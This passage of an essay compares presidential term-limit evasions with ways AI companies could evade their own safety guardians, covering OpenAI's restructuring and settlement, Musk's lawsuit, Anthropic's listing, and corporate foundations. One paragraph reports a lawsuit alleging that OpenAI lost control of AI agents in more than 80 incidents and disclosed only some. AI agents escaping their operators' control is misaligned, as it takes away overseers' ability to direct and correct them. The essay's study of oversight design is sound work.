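5. **What staff and information do they have?** Look for at least one technical employee whom only the guardian can dismiss, and for a right to question the company's staff without a manager present. Then pick a serious incident from the past year and find out when the guardian first heard of it.
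6. **Have they ever refused anything?** Ask for the date, what the managers wanted and what happened next. Kolter's two delays are worth more than a page of formal powers, though a delay of a week that cost nothing would be worth much less than one that cost OpenAI a product launch. If the guardian has never refused anything, ask for the closest it has come, and speak to whoever was on the other side.

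## Check who would stop an evasion

A company can evade every limit described so far in at least one way. Whether it does may depend on who would notice and whether they could do anything about it.

### What stopped the presidents who failed

Of the 20 failed attempts in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues, 15 tried to amend the constitution, and 12 of those met popular resistance. The president gave up quickly in four of the 12 cases and pressed on in the other eight, setting off serious unrest. In Zambia and Nigeria the president's own party turned against him, and in Colombia a court stopped the amendment.

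These figures show that most failed evasions met resistance, but some successful ones did too. In Cameroon in 2008, opposition legislators walked out of parliament and riots broke out, partly over Paul Biya's plan to abolish his term limit. Biya used force, dozens of people died, and the amendment passed. The survey doesn't count how many successful evasions met protests, so we can't use it to calculate how likely a protest is to succeed.

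Courts helped far more presidents evade term limits than they stopped. Versteeg and colleagues describe Colombia's constitutional court as the only court that has ever halted an evasion, though their own cases suggest that this is slightly too strong. A regional court defeated the one failed attempt at reinterpretation. In Guatemala, the constitution barred a president's close relatives from running to succeed him, so in 2011 President Álvaro Colom and his wife, Sandra Torres, sought a divorce to let her run. The supreme court saw the divorce as a way around the ban and kept her off the ballot.

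### Colombia's ruling on a third term

In 2004 Colombia's Congress amended the constitution so that President Álvaro Uribe could run for a second term, and the constitutional court allowed it. The judges reasoned that voters would still choose freely, that the bodies that check the president would keep their authority, and that he would gain no new powers.

Congress then approved a referendum on a third term. The court struck it down on 26 February 2010 on two grounds. The judges ruled seven to two that the procedure had defects, which Uribe's supporters could perhaps have corrected in another attempt. They also ruled five to four that the change was so great that it amounted to replacing the constitution.

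The second ground is an example of what lawyers call an unconstitutional constitutional amendment. The argument is that the power to amend a constitution doesn't include the power to replace it, which only the people can do, through a new constituent assembly. An amendment can therefore follow the full procedure and still be void. In some countries, such as Niger and Tunisia, the constitution expressly forbids any change to the term limit, so judges can enforce a written rule. Colombia's constitution had no such clause, so its judges inferred the restriction from what it means to amend a constitution.

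This doctrine directly addresses evasion because it lets a court consider a rule's purpose even when the correct procedure was followed. But the judges have to decide how much change is too much. Colombia's court drew the line between a second term and a third by one vote, against a president whose approval rating was 90% according to some reports. Judges can also use the idea to remove term limits. Honduras's supreme court later stretched a similar argument to set aside part of the original constitution, including the term limit.

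Charity law has something like this doctrine, although the comparison is an inference. The directors of a charity may change how it works, but they can't simply redirect its assets to a different purpose, even by a unanimous vote. An ordinary company can drop its public benefit purpose with enough votes. This difference gave two state officials leverage over OpenAI that nobody has over Anthropic.

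### Niger in 2009 and Senegal in 2024

Uribe obeyed the court, but Mamadou Tandja of Niger disobeyed his country's judges, even though they had a much clearer text to apply. Niger's 1999 constitution allowed two five-year terms and barred any amendment to that limit. In May 2009, near the end of his second term, Tandja announced a referendum that would give him three more years in office while the country adopted a constitution without the limit.

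The constitutional court advised that this was unlawful, and Tandja dissolved parliament. In June the court formally ruled against him. He replaced the judges and began to rule by decree, using emergency powers that required the approval of the parliament he had dissolved. In August, about 90% of voters reportedly backed him in a referendum that the opposition boycotted. No president in the survey openly ignored the constitution, but Tandja came very close.

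Unions and opposition parties protested, West Africa's regional bloc suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. In February 2010 soldiers overthrew Tandja. The next constitution restored the two-term limit and again made it unamendable. The judges were right about the law, but a ruling stops a president only if he accepts it or if other people make the consequences of defying it too severe.

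Senegal is the best evidence since the survey that a court can stop an evasion. President Macky Sall's last term ended in early April 2024, and the election to replace him was due on 25 February. Early that month he signed a decree postponing it, and the National Assembly moved it to 15 December. According to ConstitutionNet's *In Senegal, constitutional council finds election delay unconstitutional* (2024), the Constitutional Council cancelled both decisions on 15 February.

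The next day Sall promised to hold the election "as soon as possible", according to Adé and Mefo Newuh's *Senegal* (2024). A national dialogue then proposed 2 June, which was still after his term ended. JURIST's *Constitutional Court of Senegal sets presidential election for March after multiple delays* (2024) reports that the Council rejected that date too and required a vote before the end of Sall's term. Senegal voted on 24 March, and the opposition candidate Bassirou Diomaye Faye won.

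Sall had already said that he would not run again, so he stood to gain months in office rather than another full term. He was still attempting the delay route, which had worked all four times in the survey. NDI argues that massive public opposition "stiffened the resolve" of the judges. NDI supports such campaigns and so has some incentive to credit them, but the same Council had let Abdoulaye Wade run for a third term in 2012, so unusual bravery among the judges probably doesn't explain the result alone. Senegal qualifies the survey's finding more than it overturns it, because the Council had a fixed date to enforce, a public that was already protesting, and a president who backed down.

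### Burkina Faso and Paraguay

In 2014, after 27 years in power, Blaise Compaoré tried to change Burkina Faso's constitution so that he could run again. He seemed to have enough votes in parliament. But several prominent allies had left to form an opposition party that January, and in October a broad coalition brought tens of thousands of people into the streets. Protesters burned the parliament building before legislators could vote, and the army forced Compaoré to resign.

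Burkina Faso stopped its president from evading the term limit in 2014, but security forces killed protesters, and the army, which had decided the outcome, seized power twice in 2022. NDI lists the country both among those that stopped a president and among those where leaders have circumvented or removed the limit.

Paraguay allows its presidents a single five-year term. In March 2017 supporters of President Horacio Cartes and of a former president, Fernando Lugo, who both wanted to run again, worked together to change the Senate's rules and pass an amendment there allowing re-election. The opposition Liberal party called for protests, and journalists' associations and the Catholic Church also opposed the change. Protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died. Within three weeks Cartes wrote to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run, and Congress voted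 the amendment down.

Only about 3,000 of the country's more than six million people protested in the capital. The breadth of the opposition probably mattered more than its size, since Cartes could not dismiss the Church as a political rival.

Some opponents of a third term simply expect to profit from a new president. In Malawi, several important businessmen wanted Bakili Muluzi to leave office because they hoped to win more government contracts under his successor. A drafter looking for people to defend a limit shouldn't dismiss this motive, because it may last longer than enthusiasm for a principle.

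### Why a clear rule helps people to resist

Most people who dislike what a president is doing will stay at home if they expect everyone else to. The political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power. If only one group resists him, it fails and ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. He can therefore abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other, much as Cartes offered Lugo's supporters the chance to run their own candidate again.

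Each group will resist only if it expects the other to join in, and the two may disagree about what counts as an abuse. A constitution can help by giving them the same standard for judging abuses. In *Parchment, Equilibria, and Institutions* (2000), John Carey makes the related argument that written rules work partly by creating shared expectations about what other people will do.

Suppose a person gains 3 by joining a protest that succeeds and loses 1 by joining one that fails. If *p* is the chance of success, her expected gain from joining is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1, so she should join if she thinks success is more than 25% likely. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

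Now suppose she is certain that the president has broken the rule but has to guess whether others agree. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Clear breach | Vague breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most others also see a breach | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of success if they do | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of success if they don't | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of success | 54.5% | 21.5% |
| Value of joining | +1.18 | −0.14 |

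She joins in the first case and stays at home in the second, although she is equally sure of the breach in both. A president can also make joining more dangerous. If she stood to lose 4 instead of 1 from failure, she would need a 57% chance of success to join, and she would stay at home even after a clear breach.

The example leaves out that she gets the benefit even if the protest succeeds without her. The 3 therefore has to be something she gains only by taking part, such as the respect of her friends or a place in the next government. People also hide their opinions from pollsters and each other in countries where criticism is dangerous. A small protest can then grow very fast, because it shows people that others agree with them.

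The survey's numbers loosely fit the theory. Presidents failed in 15 of 40 attempts at amendment, which usually involves a public vote on a known date, but in only one of 14 attempts by fresh start, reinterpretation or delay. The comparison is suggestive at best, because presidents choose the route they expect to work.

The theory implies that companies should choose triggers that people outside the decision can see. If a safety policy requires a test by 1 March, an engineer who notices that nobody has run it can expect her colleagues to notice too. If the policy only requires the company to "strongly consider" a pause, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that it has broken its word.

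### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of outsiders changing an AI company's plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI intended to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

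In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and law professors published "Not for Private Gain", an open letter to attorneys general Jennings and Bonta. According to Frazier, the group urged them to demand "answers to fundamental questions" and to make sure that the nonprofit kept control. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding talks with both attorneys general.

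It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because both reviews had begun months earlier and Jennings says her office and Bonta's prompted the change. But the signers supplied legal arguments and public support at a useful time. On 12 May some of them sent a second letter about what was still missing, including a limit on investors' profits and a clear legal duty to put the mission before profit. The October settlement imposed that duty only for decisions about safety and security, and it did not restore the limit on profits.

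Many of the promises in that settlement would mean little if nobody could enforce them. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI has several terms for this purpose:

- Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.
- The state can hire experts to review certain major changes and send the nonprofit the bill.
- A notice of such a change doesn't count until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts.
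- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The company must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission.

California has legal standing, a court to go to, regular information and a way to pay for advice, and few of the people who resisted presidents had anything comparable.

The agreement also has weaknesses. The two sides can end it without anyone else's approval, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta secured, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. An official who wants to keep a large employer in the state has some reason to go easy on it.

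Other critics thought the settlement had protected a power the nonprofit never used. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's safety committee has requested two delays, which partly answers this criticism.

Frazier doubted that states had the capacity to police companies like OpenAI, and proposed a federal charter for leading AI developers. California has since shown more determination than he expected. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they misled the public by promising strict control of experiments they did not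 properly monitor. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply whether or not a company has a nonprofit parent. If he wins, other companies will have reason to fear that a false statement about a voluntary safety practice could be unlawful. But the theory wouldn't cover a company that openly weakened its policy. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, so the binding orders he seeks matter far more.

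Other states are jointly investigating OpenAI as well, but their investigation has little to do with the nonprofit's control of the company. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that it began in June and concerns user safety, data and the protection of children.

### Why Musk's lawsuit failed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He claimed that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. The Associated Press reported that he wanted to oust Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business.

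After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to the Free Press Journal, the time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her view that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

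The jury never reached the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also left open whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach and whether Musk's efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have counted against him. Musk said he would appeal, but even a successful appeal on the time limits would leave the merits to be decided later.

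Time limits on lawsuits make a gradual evasion hard to challenge. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 but did not propose ending the nonprofit's control until December 2024. Someone who sues after the first step may look alarmist, but waiting for the last step may leave it too late to sue. Under a three-year limit, a claim filed in 2024 can cover only events since 2021.

A drafter can reduce this problem with a clause under which every new breach starts its own period. The agreement could also require the company to certify each year that it still complies. A false certificate would then be a new breach with its own date.

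Musk had the money to sue and a strong motive, since he owned a competing AI business. That motive also made it easy for OpenAI to portray the case as a rival's attack. But the trial at least produced Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee.

### Employees, investors and customers

Employees are well placed to notice an evasion. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could also coordinate within days, but they did so against the board, which was the company's guardian. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes mixed motives at Anthropic too, where true believers in the mission work beside "IPO hopefuls".

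The earlier arithmetic shows why shares matter. Suppose an engineer values a promised pause at 3 but expects it to reduce the value of her shares by 4. A successful protest would leave her worse off by 1, so she won't join however confident she is that her colleagues will. If she had already sold half her shares, she would lose only 2 on the rest and come out ahead by 1. If a failed protest would leave her worse off by 1, she would then join once she thought success was more than 50% likely.

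A stock market listing could therefore make employees slightly better defenders over time, because they can sell their shares. It could also make them richer and more willing to leave without a fight. An auditor should find out how much unsold stock the safety staff hold, and whether they would lose any of it by resigning in protest.

Former employees may be more useful than current ones. They know where to look, and the chief executive can't dismiss them. Page Hedley, who used to work at OpenAI, signed both letters to the attorneys general. A drafter could give former staff an explicit right to report concerns to the guardian, whatever their confidentiality agreements say.

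Investors are likely to object to an evasion only if the company lied to them about it or if they fear the legal consequences.

Each customer can switch to a competitor without waiting for the others. But most customers benefit when a company releases a better model sooner, and few will read its safety policy. A large customer such as a bank could do more if its contract let it leave without penalty whenever the developer weakened a named safeguard. The developer would then have to consider the revenue it could lose before making the change.

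### The campaign against Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026 a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They also wrote that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", though "quietly" seems unfair because Anthropic published its decision to drop the pause and its reasons.

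In *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported a remarkable range of signers. They included Nate Soares, who heads a research institute known for its warnings about AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, also signed.

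The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a challenge ahead of the public offering. Protesters had also left messages outside Anthropic's headquarters (Combs, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). The shares began trading the next day anyway (McQue, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Ten days after the statement, Nolan described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company.

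The campaign thus had no visible effect on the listing, but investors had made most of their decisions by then, so this isn't a fair test of everything it might achieve. Nolan also writes that Anthropic is losing allies who helped build it, which could eventually make it harder for the company to recruit people or persuade lawmakers.

The campaigners who wrote the earlier letters about OpenAI addressed two officials who could go to court. They wrote before the decision was final and asked the officials to preserve one specific thing. Anthropic's critics had a coalition at least as broad as Paraguay's, but they had no pending official decision to influence. They also asked readers to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power without saying what any particular reader should do.

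### Rehearsing an evasion

A drafter can test a list of defenders by picking one evasion and checking who on the list would stop it. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to narrow the safety committee's power to stop a release, and the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, agree.

Under the California agreement, the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. But the 21-day minimum applies only to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California, so notice of a change that weakens the committee could arrive the day before it takes effect. The state's right to charge the nonprofit for expert advice depends on the same list, so California may not be able to bill it for a study of such a change.

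OpenAI would not have to tell the public, so campaigners, former staff and customers might not find out until long afterwards. A warning would most likely come from the committee itself. If Kolter resigned and explained why, everyone else would know that something had happened and that others knew it too.

Anthropic has nearly the opposite problem. If its board deleted the trust's veto over certain Risk Reports, outsiders would see the new text by the day it took effect. But Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general represents its beneficiaries or has a right to review the change first. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, if they were willing to confront the board.

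Either company could address much of this with one clause: "No change to the guardian's powers takes effect until 21 days after the company has published the proposed text and sent it to a named outside body, which may ask a court to block it." The outside body would have standing to sue, and publication would give everyone else a deadline to act.

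## Choose designs that have held

A waiting period before a rule change, like the 21 days just suggested, is a mild form of a protection that many constitutions use. Other constitutions stop the current president from benefiting from a change, or make one clause harder to amend than the rest. A few companies have given control to a foundation or trust that nobody can buy. Some of these designs have lasted for decades, but a design can last simply because nobody attacked it, so the most useful cases are those where somebody did.

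### Clauses that exclude the incumbent

Most presidents who change a term limit want to stay in office themselves. An exclusion clause takes away that reward. The country can still change the limit, but the change doesn't help the current president.

South Korea's 1987 constitution allows a president a single five-year term. Under Article 128, an amendment that lengthens the term or permits re-election has no effect for "the President in office at the time of the proposal". Dixon and Landau see the appeal of this rule, because legislators who don't know who will benefit from a change have to judge it on its long-term merits.

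The clause is now under some strain. President Lee Jae Myung campaigned in 2025 on replacing the single term with two four-year terms, and said the change would not apply to him. *Why debate over Lee's possible second term resurfaced* (Yi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the speaker of the National Assembly, Cho Jeong-sik, called a second term for a sitting president "a matter for the people to decide". The opposition leader said any such attempt would be "a real insurrection". Cho wrote the day after his own remark that Article 128 should be respected. In September, Lee promised that his term would never run past 2 June 2030, according to *Lee reaffirms he will not seek reelection through constitutional revision* (The Korea Times, 2026).

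The episode fits Weingast's theory, because a politician merely hinted at a breach and everybody could point to the same sentence. But it isn't a full test, because Lee couldn't have changed the limit alone even if Article 128 didn't exist. The Korea Times' *Lee must say no to 2nd term* (2026) reports that the ruling party has 161 of the Assembly's 300 seats, 39 short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

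The clause also hasn't removed suspicion. *Assembly to lead constitutional amendment; Speaker rules out Lee's reelection* (Park, 2026) describes Cho's plan for a 2027 amendment that would exclude Lee, perhaps explicitly. The opposition still refuses to discuss any revision while Lee is president.

Article 128 also doesn't expressly protect itself, so a president with enough votes could repeal the exclusion and then lengthen the term. Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution closed this gap. Section 328(7) excludes incumbents from any extension of their time in office, and section 328(9) requires a referendum to change section 328.

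In 2026 Zimbabwe's parliament bypassed both subsections without changing the text of either. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven and applied the longer term to the current president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, "notwithstanding section 328(7)". In *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power*, Nyathi (2026) calls this an attempt to amend the subsection without amending it. The government held no referendum. The Zimbabwean's *ConCourt reserves judgment in Kawa and Machingura challenge to CAB3* (2026) reports that the bill won 216 votes in the National Assembly, 29 more than it needed. Mnangagwa signed it in July and can now stay in office until 2030.

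The government says it has kept the two-term limit and changed only the length of the terms. That is true, but the drafters wrote section 328(7) to cover the length of terms as well as their number. In allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), Lovemore Madhuku, a lawyer for two of the challengers, says that parliament's side did not deny what the section requires and argued only that the word "notwithstanding" had overridden it.

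Zimbabwe's Constitutional Court heard several challenges in November and had not ruled by the end of the month. allAfrica reported that the court had to delay one hearing by a week because the challengers objected to the participation of judges added by the same amendment. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Court Challenges Renew Diaspora Scrutiny of the 2030 Amendment* (2026) adds that two more cases will wait until January 2027. If the court upholds the law, a single word will have been enough to get around one of the most carefully drafted exclusion clauses in the world.

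According to Verfassungsblog (2026), Liberia is the only other African country with such a clause, and it has held there for 40 years. Those years include two civil wars, so the record is less reassuring than it sounds.

A drafter can learn three things from these cases.

- **Say what happens to a later text that conflicts.** "Any later rule that has this effect is void unless it passed by the procedure for changing this clause" would have answered the "notwithstanding" argument directly.
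- **Cover everyone who might benefit.** Korean newspapers often describe Article 128 as excluding the president in office when an amendment passes, but the text excludes the one in office when somebody proposes it. A president who took office between the two dates could benefit.
- **Treat loosening and tightening differently.** Dixon and Landau point out that presidents have abused the idea that new rules apply only to the future. Blaise Compaoré removed Burkina Faso's term limit in 1997 and restored it in 2000, but without counting the years he had already served, so he could stay until 2015. A looser limit should exclude the incumbent, and a tighter one should bind him.

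The US Constitution's Twenty-Seventh Amendment applies the same idea to pay. A law that changes the salaries of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. James Madison proposed the amendment in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992. Congress had already passed a law in 1989 that raises members' pay automatically each year unless they refuse the increase. A federal appeals court ruled in 1994 that these raises comply with the amendment because an election had followed the original law. The reported 20% annual increase in OpenAI's profit cap would have worked the same way, since a single decision would have loosened the limit every year afterwards.

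An AI company could copy the exclusion clause by applying a looser safety rule only to models whose training begins after it proposes the change. The looser rule would then not help managers release a model they already have waiting. This is an inference from constitutions, and no leading developer has adopted such a rule.

### Higher thresholds for key clauses

Many constitutions have one procedure for ordinary amendments and a harder one for the clauses that matter most. Dixon and Landau call this tiered design. The argument for it is that a country can fix minor errors without giving a temporary majority control of the term limit.

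The lowest tier offers little protection. Dixon and Landau cite a count of fifteen successful changes to African term limits, and parliaments passed five of them using procedures close to those for an ordinary law. At the other extreme, Burundi required the support of 80% of its legislators, and President Pierre Nkurunziza's amendment failed by a single vote.

Nkurunziza then went to the constitutional court, which allowed him a third term in 2015. The court's vice-president, Sylvère Nimpagaritse, refused to sign the ruling and fled to Rwanda. He said that several judges had changed their votes after death threats, though others disputed his account. In 2018 Burundi held a referendum that lengthened presidential terms from five years to seven. The threshold worked, but it blocked only one of several ways to extend a president's time in office.

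A president can also choose an easier amendment tier if no independent body decides which tier applies. Ecuador's constitution demands a harder procedure for changes to its "fundamental structure". In 2015 Rafael Correa's allies abolished the limit on re-election as an ordinary amendment, which spared him a referendum he feared losing. Venezuela's government used a similar tactic. A clause should therefore name the provisions in the upper tier instead of describing them, because a description has to be interpreted.

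High thresholds also fail when one party can reach them. ConstitutionNet's *Executive Consolidation by Constitutional Disruption* explains that Zimbabwe's ruling party had used its supermajorities to dismantle other safeguards in the 2013 constitution, starting in 2017 with changes to the appointment of judges. In 2026 the justice minister warned the party's legislators that they could lose their seats if they broke ranks, and he ruled out a secret ballot. Rwanda's three-quarters rule failed for much the same reason.

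The nearest equivalent for a company is to give the guardian a separate vote on changes to named clauses. Delaware law already gives Anthropic's trust such a vote on ordinary amendments that would harm its share. Requiring a larger majority of the overall shareholder vote would help less if the founders hold most of the votes.

### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden and several other European countries require one legislature to pass a constitutional amendment and the next one to confirm it. Voters can remove the people who proposed the change before the second vote. Dixon and Landau note that a slow procedure may also take too long for the sitting president to benefit.

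This rule failed in El Salvador, where one legislature had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. President Nayib Bukele's party controlled both the legislature that left in 2024 and the one that replaced it. In the last days of its term, the outgoing legislature approved a change allowing a single legislature to amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote, and its successor ratified the change in January 2025. In a single day, on 31 July 2025, the new legislature used this procedure to abolish the limit on presidential re-election and lengthen the presidential term to six years.

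Bukele's party abolished the old procedure by following it once. The delay gave voters time to object, but most of them supported Bukele. Any delay gives opponents time to organise and a popular leader time to become less popular, but it can't make either happen.

A company could require two board votes, a year apart, to amend certain clauses, and have its guardian, such as a trust, elect directors in between. A guardian that disliked the first vote could then replace the directors before the second. A year is a very long time in AI, so this rule would suit the clauses on the company's purpose and the guardian's powers, but it would be a poor way to correct a faulty safety test.

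### Consecutive bans and lifetime bans

Dixon and Landau argue that a ban on consecutive terms works better than a lifetime ban because it lets the president return to office later. If he can run again in five years, trying to stay risks damaging his reputation with the voters he will need.

They also argue that a few years out of office provide most of the benefit of a lifetime ban. Corrales and Penfold found that sitting presidents in Latin America won re-election between 83% and 90% of the time from 1998 to 2006, while former presidents who ran again won 40% of the time, no better than other major candidates. While a former president is out of office, the successor builds a following, as Juan Manuel Santos did in Colombia. Álvaro Uribe had backed him in 2010, but the two became bitter enemies, and Santos restored a one-term limit.

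We can roughly estimate how much the hope of returning could matter. Suppose a president values another term at 1, succeeds in evading the limit with probability *s*, and loses *c* if he fails. An attempt is then worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*c*. Leaving on time is worth nothing under a lifetime ban. Under a consecutive ban, it is worth about 0.4 if he has the same chance of returning as other former presidents and doesn't mind waiting. He leaves if leaving is worth more than the attempt. The table shows how large *c* must be for him to leave.

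| Chance that evasion succeeds | Loss needed under a lifetime ban | Loss needed under a consecutive ban |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.5 | None |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 5 |

On these assumptions, a consecutive ban matters a great deal to a president who is unsure of success but much less to one who is nearly certain, because no country can easily threaten him with a loss as large as five terms in office.

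Bukele fits the bottom row. El Salvador's constitution barred him only from an immediate second term, so he could have left in 2024 and run again in 2029, at only 47, but he stayed. Dixon and Landau expect young presidents to be the most willing to wait, but they also expect popular ones, as Bukele was, to be tempted to stay.

The evidence for their theory is suggestive. In 2015 Correa accepted that his amendment would take effect only after the next election, probably because he expected to come back. Brazil has had two impeachments since its return to democracy but no serious attempt to evade its limit on consecutive terms. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva left on time in 2010 with very high approval ratings, and won the presidency again in 2022. Dixon and Landau admit that such examples aren't a proper test, because few countries use the design and many other things affect what a president does.

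Vladimir Putin is the hardest case for the theory. He obeyed Russia's limit on consecutive terms in 2008, as the theory predicts, but kept governing as prime minister. In 2020, aged 67, he reset his term count instead of planning to step aside again. He was willing to leave the presidency once with the prospect of returning, but only while he could keep control of the government from another office.

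Dixon and Landau accept the problem and suggest temporarily barring a former president from other powerful posts, including the leadership of his party. They would also bar close relatives from succeeding him, although they concede this would be unfair to spouses with their own political careers, most of whom are women. They would not bar associates, because the category is too vague and because associates often turn on their patrons.

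Panama's term limit held, but it lets presidents run again after two terms out of office. President Ricardo Martinelli tried to change the limit and then to add friendly judges, but he met protests and left office in 2014. A conviction for money laundering kept him off the ballot in 2024, and his running mate, José Raúl Mulino, took his place and won.

Presidents probably obey a ban on consecutive terms more often than a lifetime ban, but the value of that obedience depends on who governs during the gap. The equivalent for a company is a pause of fixed length instead of an indefinite halt. Managers who know they can release a model after 90 days if it passes its tests have less reason to attack the rule. The pause must also cover use of the model inside the company. Otherwise the developer could keep most of the benefit while it waited, much as Putin kept governing between his presidencies.

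### The American two-term limit

The Twenty-Second Amendment has held since 1951, but only five presidents have completed two terms under it. The limit is very hard to amend because a change needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any 13 states can block it. In January 2025 a Republican congressman, Andy Ogles, proposed allowing a third term for presidents whose first two were not consecutive. His proposal, which would have covered Donald Trump but not Barack Obama, had no realistic prospect of passing.

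Dixon and Landau call the American limit a "perilous model" for other countries, because it combines this rigidity with a lifetime ban.

Scholars have found several possible ways around the Twenty-Second Amendment, all of which depend on the word "elected". Akhil Reed Amar's scheme of swapping offices is one. In *The Twice and Future President* (1999), Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant argued more generally that the amendment restricts how a person becomes president but doesn't stop a twice-elected president from serving again. He could run for vice president and take over when the president resigned. A president could also nominate him to fill a vacancy in the vice presidency, which requires confirmation by Congress but no popular election.

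The main objection is the Twelfth Amendment, which bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from the vice presidency. The plan fails if a twice-elected president is ineligible for the office, but it might survive if he is only barred from being elected to it again. No court has decided which reading is right. The objection seems stronger on intent, since few voters in 1951 can have thought they were allowing this, but the other reading fits the words.

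Trump, who won the elections of 2016 and 2024, has left open whether he will seek a third term. When asked on 11 August 2026 whether he was serious about running again, he said, "I'd love to run, but the law is very strong". Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) reports that he did not reply when asked whether this meant no. In July he had announced a candidacy at a press dinner, apparently as a joke. His former strategist Steve Bannon said in June that they were working on alternatives and would "see what the definition of 'term limit' is".

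Several legal experts told Roll Call that these were empty threats. Trump's answer is mild evidence that a clear numerical limit works, because even a president who enjoys the speculation didn't pretend that the law allows a third term. Bannon's remark points to evasion by reinterpretation, where the wording is weakest. The hints can also do some harm even if no one evades the limit. Franklin Roosevelt's hedging before the 1940 election kept other Democrats from starting their own campaigns, and possible successors to Trump face a similar problem.

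A rule should prohibit the result as well as the usual way of reaching it. A term limit that only restricts being "elected" leaves open other ways of becoming president, whereas "No person may serve as president for more than eight years" would block most of these schemes. A clause that stops an AI company from "releasing" a model has a similar gap if a business partner could release the model under licence.

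### Foundations that control companies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, with about 28% of its shares. It has about 77% of the votes because it holds all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the B shares traded on the stock market.

The design came under serious pressure in 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and its shares fell by more than half from their peak. At many companies this would have attracted a hostile bidder or an activist investor, but here the foundation acted instead. In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation over the board's future. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as the company's chair.

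Outside shareholders could not end the foundation's control because they never had enough votes. The foundation's charter requires it to keep the A shares, and its directors could not change that alone because Danish law requires a public authority's consent. The directors also had little reason to sell, since none of them could keep the proceeds.

The foundation has a strong record of control, but it used its power to make the business more competitive. Nobody has seen it override the managers to sacrifice a large profit for a public purpose, as an AI company's guardian might have to do. Sørensen's double role also created the kind of overlap that weakens OpenAI's Foundation.

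In 2002 the trust that controlled the Hershey Company tried to give up control. Milton Hershey had left most of his chocolate business to the trust to support a school for poor children. The trust held about a third of the shares and about 77% of the votes. More than half of its wealth was in the company, so the trustees decided to sell to spread the risk. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion.

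Employees, former pupils and people in the town of Hershey protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and in September a judge temporarily blocked it. The trustees then voted ten to seven to abandon the sale. The state soon passed a law that made a future sale harder.

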